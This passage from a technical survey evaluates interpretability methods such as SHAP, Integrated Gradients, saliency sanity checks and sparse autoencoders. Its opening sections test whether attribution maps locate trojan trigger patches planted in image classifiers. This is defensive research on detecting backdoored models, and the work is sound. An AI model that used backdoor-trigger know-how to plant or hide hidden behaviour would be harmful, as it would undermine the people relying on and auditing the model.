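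An edge detector and a blank map of zeros served as controls that ignore the network. On average distance per pixel from the mask, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all methods except occlusion lost to the blank map almost every time.

A blank map does well on this measure because the patch is small. The images had 224 × 224 pixels and the patches 64 × 64, so a patch covered 8.2% of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and exactly right on the rest, so its average distance is 0.082. A map that gives every patch pixel the full score of 1 and every other pixel 0.1 does worse, with an average distance of $0.918\times0.1$, or 0.092, even though anyone looking at it would easily see the patch.

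For maps without negative scores, there is a simple rule. Let $p$ be the patch's share of the image, $a$ the average score inside the patch and $b$ the average score outside it. The map's distance is $p(1-a)+(1-p)b$ and the blank map's is $p$, so the map wins only if

$$pa>(1-p)b.$$

To beat the blank map, a method must put more than half of its total score on the patch. A random map would put 8.2% there. If a method gave patch pixels 3.3 times the score of other pixels, as SHAP did on average in the bird experiment, the patch would get about 23% of the total, which is nearly three times its share under a random map but still too little to beat the blank map.

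Casper pointed out that an attribution map can still be informative if it scores worse than a blank map, because it can draw someone's attention to the trigger without matching its exact area. He also noted that the blank map is a weak baseline, since highlighting a single pixel under the patch and leaving everything else at zero is enough to beat it.

Casper and colleagues also compare the methods by the correlation between each map and the mask. This measure ignores a uniform faint background, so the map with scores of 1 and 0.1 has a correlation of 1. A blank map can't be scored, because correlation with a constant is undefined. The edge detector did much better by this measure than before. Only occlusion beat it consistently, though five other methods, including the gradient, LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values, did somewhat better on average. Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP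 and KernelSHAP did not beat it on average.

This result counts more against SHAP and Integrated Gradients than losing to a blank map does, because a faint background can't explain it. Mixed positive and negative scores might explain part of it. If half the pixels under the patch score +1, the other half −1 and all the rest 0, the map outlines the patch exactly but has zero correlation with the mask. The patches also fooled the network on at least 80% of images but not all of them, and an accurate map need not highlight a patch that had no effect.

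Attribution methods did better on other trojans. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) measures how well attributions help to lower the network's output for the attacker's label and restore its output for the original one. Methods based on gradients, or on integrating them as Integrated Gradients does, gave the best and most stable results. The benchmark used two attacks that don't depend on a patch. One blends a pattern into the whole picture, and the other hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image. The benchmark scores the effect of the highlighted pixels instead of their overlap with a mask, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

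Both trojan tests use images that already contain the trigger. An engineer searching for an unknown trojan may have no such images, and an attribution map can only highlight what is in the image. Casper and colleagues therefore devote most of their paper to methods that construct possible triggers from scratch.

### Randomising the model instead of the ranking

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether an attribution method depends on the model at all. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and kept the method and the image the same. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned. This test differs from a comparison against a random ranking because it randomizes the network instead.

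In the main version, the researchers randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input. They used a large ImageNet classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Guided Grad-CAM, in the table below, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

| Method | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changes |
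| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map stays almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | The map looks similar, but its signs change |

A second version of the test trained networks on shuffled labels instead of randomising their weights. These networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave very different maps for them than for networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients still highlighted most of the digit, although many signs in the Integrated Gradients map changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake that map for a legitimate explanation.

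The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. When they ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, the rankings for the original and randomised networks remained similar, but when they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

A linear model shows how both can be true. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients scores each pixel by its weight times its brightness. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value because of an error in the integral, but the ranking is the same.) Suppose a white digit covers 20% of an otherwise black image, and two models have unrelated weights that are as often negative as positive. Both models give every black pixel a score of zero. For a large image, the rank correlation between the absolute values of their scores is then about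 0.98, even though the two models rank the digit's pixels in unrelated orders. If the signs are kept, the average correlation is zero, because the black pixels rank in the middle instead of at the bottom.

The zeros are correct for both models. A black pixel is the same in the picture and in the reference, so it can't account for any difference in output. The shape of the digit on the map therefore comes from the picture and the reference input, and it isn't evidence of what the network has learned. This doesn't mean that Integrated Gradients ignores the network.

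The way researchers display the maps also matters. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods …* (2018). They printed the sum of each map's raw scores beneath it. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the black reference. Rescaling every map to the same range hides the sum, so two maps can look alike even if the scores sum to 12 for the trained network and 0.1 for the random one. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling hides the sum, but argue that it wouldn't change how people perceive the picture.

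They did not test SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP (also called DeepSHAP) responds to randomised weights, as do the other methods it tested that leave the gradient calculation unmodified. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully randomised classifier no longer depended on which parts of the image were present, so KernelSHAP gave the same score everywhere. KernelSHAP passes easily in such a case, but correctly explaining a network that ignores its input is little evidence of how well it explains a trained one.

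### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail the test because of the images used. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the digit is the only object, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to it. The correct maps for the two networks would then be nearly the same.

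To test whether the maps reflected what a network had learned or just what was in the image, the researchers used images with more than one object. In one task, each image showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to recognise the added shape, each with 99% accuracy. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the right object for each network and differed from a random network's map. In another task, the researchers put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

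So guided backpropagation maps do sometimes depend on what the network has learned, although the original test seemed to imply that they never do. The evidence is limited, since Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye and tested only guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. The original finding still matters for ordinary photographs, where users can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

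Another objection concerns the order of randomisation. According to the summary in *Playing the network backward*, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that similarity scores can stay deceptively high when researchers start randomising the weights from the output layer. Structure from the image and the scale of the network's internal activity survive the randomisation, so two maps can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the learned weights.

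The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which introduces an image classifier with built-in explanations, compares maps before and after full randomisation on a sample of 28. Three of its six methods show this. Attention Rollout combines a network's attention weights across layers, and RISE scores pixels by covering random parts of the image. The last column gives the overlap between the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps, which would be about 0.10 if the rankings were unrelated.

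| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-tenth overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The RISE map hardly changed by cosine similarity, but the new map is unrelated to the old one by the other two measures. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the scores are positive and of similar size. If two pixels have scores of 1.0 and 1.1, swapping the scores reverses the ranking, but the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is still 0.995.

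Integrated Gradients changed most on only two of the paper's four measures, cosine similarity and one other measure of distance. On rank correlation and overlap, four of the other five methods scored lower, which means they changed more. The paper's figures therefore don't support its description of Integrated Gradients as the method most clearly sensitive to the weights on all four measures. The overlap for Integrated Gradients was more than twice the chance level, which fits the earlier finding that part of the map comes from the picture.

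Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favour. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could generate a map of random numbers, using the network's weights only as the seed. Any change to the weights would change the map completely, so the program would pass even though its maps explain nothing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods, and suggest comparing them on specific tasks with a planted answer.

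### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers can also use the model's own output as the known answer. They show people examples, with or without explanations, and ask them to predict what the model will do with a new input. If the explanations convey something about the model, the people who saw them should predict its output more accurately.

The group without explanations is essential for comparison. If a classifier names the object correctly in 90% of photographs, people can predict its answer 90% of the time by naming the object themselves. A high score from people who saw attribution maps therefore would not show on its own that the maps helped. The photographs that the classifier gets wrong are a better test, because to predict those answers people have to know something about the classifier as well as the picture.

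Casper and colleagues survey such evaluations and conclude that attribution methods often struggle to beat trivial controls. In one study they cite, attributions were less useful for the task than examples from the dataset. Showing people examples is a stricter control than showing them nothing. It is also closer to the choice a developer has, since anyone who can compute an attribution map for a dataset can also look through the examples and the model's predictions.

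## What a faithful explanation has to satisfy

Two models decide whether a bank grants a loan (1) or not (0), based on whether the applicant has a steady job ($x_1$) and a guarantor ($x_2$), each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first model grants the loan only if the applicant has both, so it computes the product $x_1x_2$. The second grants it if the applicant has at least one, so it computes the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. An applicant who has both gets the loan under either model, and with the reference input $(0,0)$, SHAP gives each feature a score of 1/2 in both models.

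If she loses her job, the product falls to 0 and she loses the loan, but the maximum stays at 1 and she keeps it. She can't tell from her scores which would happen, even though they are correct Shapley values and add up to the whole change in output.

### Necessity, sufficiency and fair division

A feature is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if it produces the output without the others. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient in the product model, and sufficient but not necessary in the maximum model. Fair division is a separate question. The two features play interchangeable roles in both models, so they should get equal shares in each.

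With two features and this reference input, the SHAP score of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the feature adds to the output on its own, and the second is how much the output loses without it. SHAP therefore averages a measure of sufficiency with a measure of necessity. The brackets are 0 and 1 for the product and 1 and 0 for the maximum, so the average is 1/2 in both cases.

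Integrated Gradients has the same problem. The maximum has a kink along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so a smooth function with the same on/off outputs, $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, is easier to work with. At the point $(\alpha,\alpha)$, the slope for $x_1$ is $\alpha$ in the product model and $1-\alpha$ in the smooth one, and both slopes average 1/2 along the line.

The scores depend on using a single reference input. If all four on/off combinations serve as reference data, equally weighted, each feature scores 3/8 in the product model and 1/8 in the maximum model. But this difference comes only from the models' average outputs, 1/4 and 3/4. Completeness fixes the total scores at 3/4 and 1/4, and symmetry splits each total equally between the two features. Someone who knew the average output and the symmetry could work out the scores without SHAP.

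So an explanation can be complete without being faithful. Two random numbers rescaled to sum to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, would be complete for either model. Conversely, the effect of removing each feature alone is 1 for the product and 0 for the maximum. These effects correctly describe each removal, but they aren't complete because they sum to 2 for the product and 0 for the maximum, instead of 1.

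The three questions have the same answer only when features don't interact. In $x_1+3x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removing $x_2$ costs 3, adding it alone gains 3, and its fair share is 3. With interactions, a third number can separate the two loan models:

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

The interaction between two binary features is 1 for their product, which is nonzero only when both are present, and −1 for their maximum, where either one is enough. But a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and larger groups can interact too.

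### Reflecting the model's reasoning

Most researchers define faithfulness informally. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) for the usual definition, that an explanation is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. This definition rules out judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible, but it doesn't specify what counts as reasoning.

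Suppose two networks compute the maximum in different ways:

$$x_1+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The first network passes $x_1$ through and uses $x_2$ only for a correction, while the second reverses their roles. Their outputs are the same for every input. If "reasoning" means the steps inside the network, faithful explanations of the two should differ. Neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients can give different explanations, because SHAP uses only the outputs and Integrated Gradients uses their slopes, which are also the same wherever they exist.

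Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the axioms for comparing attribution methods. A method that has it can be faithful only to how a model responds to inputs, not to how the model computes the response, though many researchers consider the property a virtue. An engineer who wants to know how the model computes its response has to look inside the network.

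The informal definition also provides no test. Two people could agree that an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning and still have no procedure for deciding whether a given heatmap does. (Nor does meeting it make an explanation informative, as Günther and colleagues' trivial explanations illustrate.)

### Predicting the effects of interventions

Madsen and colleagues replace the informal definition with two conditions. Someone first has to name a set of interventions, such as masking words, and a tolerance for error. An attribution is then faithful if it meets both of these:

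- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance.
- **Validity:** the interventions produce inputs or internal states of a kind that the model encountered in training.

The loan models illustrate what agreement requires. Suppose the interventions are removing the job, removing the guarantor, and removing both, and the user predicts each effect by adding the scores of the features she removes.

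| Removed | Real drop, product | Real drop, maximum | Drop predicted by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SHAP correctly predicts the drop from removing both features, because completeness guarantees it, but its prediction for removing either one is off by 1/2. Other scores have a smaller worst error. In the product model, giving each feature 2/3 predicts a drop of 2/3 for removing either feature and 4/3 for removing both, so every prediction is off by 1/3. In the maximum model, giving each feature 1/3 has the same worst error. No other pair of scores does better, so no additive attribution can meet a tolerance below 1/3 for these models. The best scores also differ between the two models, which is possible only because they don't have to sum to 1.

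The result depends on which interventions are chosen. If the only intervention is to replace the whole input with the reference, any complete attribution matches the change in the model's output perfectly, including the random numbers rescaled to the right total. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little until its author names the interventions and argues that they match what the user wants to know. For a loan applicant considering a small rise in income, the interventions should be small local changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that complete and linear scores can't reliably predict even the direction of the effect of such changes.

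Agreement can also be true by definition. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the measured change in the output when the mask replaces that word, so the scores agree perfectly with the effects of masking one word. The condition is a real test only when the scores have to predict an effect that nobody has measured, such as that of masking two words together. A list of measured effects is still useful, but compiling one amounts to querying the model directly.

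The validity requirement addresses the long-standing objection that removing features creates inputs unlike the training data. Meeting it depends as much on how the model was trained as on the explanation, so an ordinary trained network may have no valid intervention.

### Stability under retraining

A bank may retrain its model every month and want the explanations to stay the same. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Here "complete" means that the ranking places one feature above the other in every pair, not that the scores meet the sum condition. The claim applies to rankings of features by overall importance, such as average absolute SHAP score over a dataset, not by their scores for one prediction.

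A ranking of features by importance can't always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose income and debt are correlated and a model can rely on either. One training run gives them importances of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete one has to put either income or debt first. A ranking that is both stable and complete therefore gets the order wrong for one of the models.

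The researchers propose giving up completeness and reporting a tie. But by their own definition, a ranking is faithful only if it puts income above debt whenever income is more important to the model. A tie is therefore unfaithful to the first model, where income matters more, and to the second, where debt does. So faithfulness and stability conflict even if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. The proposal works under a weaker definition, which requires only that a faithful ranking never reverse the model's order. Ties are then acceptable, and the conflict arises only when a ranking must be faithful, stable and complete.

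The proof requires that training can produce models with opposite rankings, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. If debt is a noisy copy of income, for example, every training run may favour income, and a single ranking can then fit all the models. The preprint argues that opposite rankings are inevitable when the correlated features are interchangeable, but it describes one step of the argument as informal.

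The researchers checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe trained models. For boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, their formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one will be 5.26 times as important as the other. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured feature 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

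The practical warning doesn't depend on that formula. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and says that averaging the importances over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. These figures come from the researchers' own survey and experiments. (Like Sarpong and Commey, they misread Bilodeau and colleagues, saying that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.)

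Stability under retraining is a poor condition for faithfulness to one model. If two models rely on different features, faithful explanations of them have to differ. An alphabetical list of features stays the same under retraining but doesn't explain the model. An average over 25 models may also poorly describe the one model that rejected a particular applicant.

Stability matters more when the explanation method is rerun on a fixed model, because any changes in the explanation then come from choices or noise in the method.

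### Models trained to be explained

Madsen and colleagues argue that the failures of existing methods all stem from not training models to support explanation. They work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet their conditions. The last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 sanity checks of attribution maps.

The model has eight billion parameters and learns by restoring words that the training procedure has randomly masked. A masked word is therefore an ordinary input for it, which meets the validity condition for masking. Near its output, the model also has a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts, such as "sports". The score of each possible next word is a sum:

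$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to word $y$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no named concept accounts for. If the score for "goal" is 5, with 3 from "sports", 0.5 from "travel" and 1.5 unexplained, removing the contribution of "sports" lowers the score to exactly 2.

This resembles completeness, except that the model itself computes the sum, whereas SHAP imposes one on a finished model. Because the last step is additive, necessity, sufficiency and fair division coincide for the concepts. The guarantee covers only that step. The layers below it, which determine how active "sports" is, remain as hard to explain as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model transparent.

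A label can also be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. In the researchers' example, a concept named "sports" might also encode information about gender. Removing it would have the predicted effect, but a user would misunderstand why. The researchers therefore also require each label to describe its concept accurately, and the named concepts to account for a stated share of the output, which is 70% in the "goal" example. Language models did most of the labelling, and an annotation counts as successful if it scores at least 2 out of 5 for relevance to the text. The researchers set this threshold low to catch minor topics, but imprecise labels can also pass it.

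The company behind Steerling-8B reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. For a better test, the company trained a series of smaller models with and without the concept layer. It reports that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same across scales.

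Training a model with random masks can also make its explanations misleading, because it changes which words the model relies on. Suppose two words in a prompt always carry the same information. A model trained only on complete text may rely on just one of them, so masking that word ruins the prediction. Training with random masks teaches the model to use whichever word is visible. Masking either one alone then changes nothing, just as removing one of two equal inputs doesn't change their maximum. Scores of zero for both words are accurate in this case, but a user could easily conclude that neither word matters.

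*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different kind of explanation, the reasons that a language model writes for its own answers. Two Llama models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer. The researchers used either LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients to compute how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. They then measured the rank correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores, and trained the models to prefer explanations with a high correlation.

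The correlations improved without any loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other. The methods also disagreed before training. For the larger model on common-sense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. So the training aligned explanations with one attribution method, whose faithfulness is in doubt. Admoni and colleagues therefore call their goal self-consistency, not faithfulness. An explanation could draw on the word "woman" in the question exactly as much as the answer did without mentioning the word.

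### Random controls for internal features

Researchers can try to explain a trained model through its internal features instead of scoring its inputs. The study of SHAP on GPT-2 Small took the features of a sparse autoencoder as given. Researchers can ask whether those features reveal more about a model than random ones, just as they use removal tests to ask whether attribution scores beat a random baseline.

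Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomisation test used on attribution maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a feature, a language model describes what activates it, and a language model then uses the description to judge which marked words in new texts activated it. In many settings, especially for the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When they replaced the input words with noise, scores fell to near chance.

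In the random networks, however, a feature typically responded to one or a few words, while in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if it reveals little about what the network has learned.

Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made this point in reply and noted that Anthropic had run the same control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version produced many single-word features, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had created structure beyond the statistics of the text. Heap and colleagues cite that result, along with one in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure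 from trained chess models than from random ones. They also defend the method on the grounds that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, which the autoencoder may be describing faithfully. The dispute is therefore mostly about the score, which can't establish that a feature reflects learning.

A different control keeps the trained language model but holds part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first has frozen random decoder directions, the second has a frozen random encoder, and the third trains the decoder directions but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting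 points at 0.8 or more. Most of the results come from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

The researchers conclude that these controls match trained autoencoders on the standard measures. This is largely true of the third version. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for trained ones, and it explained 79% of the variation in the model's activity, against 85%. It also did as well as the trained version or better in a causal editing test, where the goal is to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

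But the third version isn't very random, because it leaves a lot of room for learning. Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that training favours, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$.

The stricter controls did worse. With random decoder directions, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variation and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 for causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. With a random encoder, it explained 60% of the variation and scored 0.63 for causal editing, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Madsen and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that random versions match trained ones on causal editing, because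 only the version that could still learn did so.

Even the strictest control did well on sparse probing, a common measure. Researchers search the whole dictionary for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a profession, and then use it to classify new texts. In one comparison, random directions and trained ones both reached an accuracy of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a concept by chance. A good probing result is therefore little evidence that training found the right features.

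They also ran a test with a known answer, training four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three kinds explained around 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions; one kind found only three. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active for each input, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most common directions. So an autoencoder can reproduce a network's activity without finding what produced it, but the outcome depends heavily on the design. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the measures, not as a case against sparse autoencoders.

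Results from other data also differ. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the control with random decoder directions to two models that summarise places on Earth as lists of numbers. Every trained autoencoder reproduced those summaries better than the control did. For one of the models, with 16 features active, training reduced the unexplained part from 47% to 8.4%. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested whether a trained autoencoder's directions gave a better starting point than random ones for another algorithm that searches for features. They did in small problems, where the algorithm needed about 50 fewer rounds of computation. Once the number of features reached about 5,000, the advantage disappeared, and neither starting point led to a good result.

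Interpretability scores need a random control even for models designed to be readable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for a language model in which few neurons are active at once, and 0.605 for a conventional model that predicts equally well with an eighth of the width. Guessing would score 0.5. People or programs can therefore describe the sparse neurons more easily. But Korznikov and colleagues' barely movable features scored 0.88 on a similar test, so a high score alone doesn't show that the neurons carry learned concepts. An untrained sparse model would be a useful control.

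### Two descriptions of the same network

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an autoencoder retrained on the same data with a different random seed often keeps fewer than half of its features, although common and clear-cut ones tend to survive. The language model stays fixed, so, unlike with the bank's retrained models, a change in the model can't explain the difference.

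Descriptions that disagree can both be true. Suppose a dictionary contains the feature directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the network's activity is $(1,1)$. The activity can then be described equally well as the first two features together or as the third alone. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the features as one valid approximation among several, and to check each feature by intervening on it. Switching the feature off should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating only that feature should produce the concept, and the effect should match the feature's label. The first two checks test for necessity and sufficiency, as in the loan example.

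Researchers also connect internal features into circuits, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model produces an output. In one approach, they build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers, which process each word position separately, for cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. They can then trace how one feature influences the next.

The replacement can match the original exactly on a single prompt because researchers copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add a correction for the features' errors. Random features would also match exactly with such a correction, just as random scores can satisfy completeness after rescaling, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

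Without these aids, the test is meaningful. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's for only about 50% of prompts. That is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of thousands of words, but a circuit may still describe a model that would often have given a different answer from the original. They add that results for larger models and unfamiliar text are scarce. Korznikov and colleagues say researchers could apply their frozen controls to transcoders, but haven't done so themselves.

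Interventions on internal features are a stronger test of a circuit, but they have the same difficulty as the loan models. If either of two features is enough to carry a concept, switching off only one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly drop both from the circuit. Switching off both at once would reveal the redundancy, but the dictionary of 73,728 features that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma has about 2.7 billion pairs to test.
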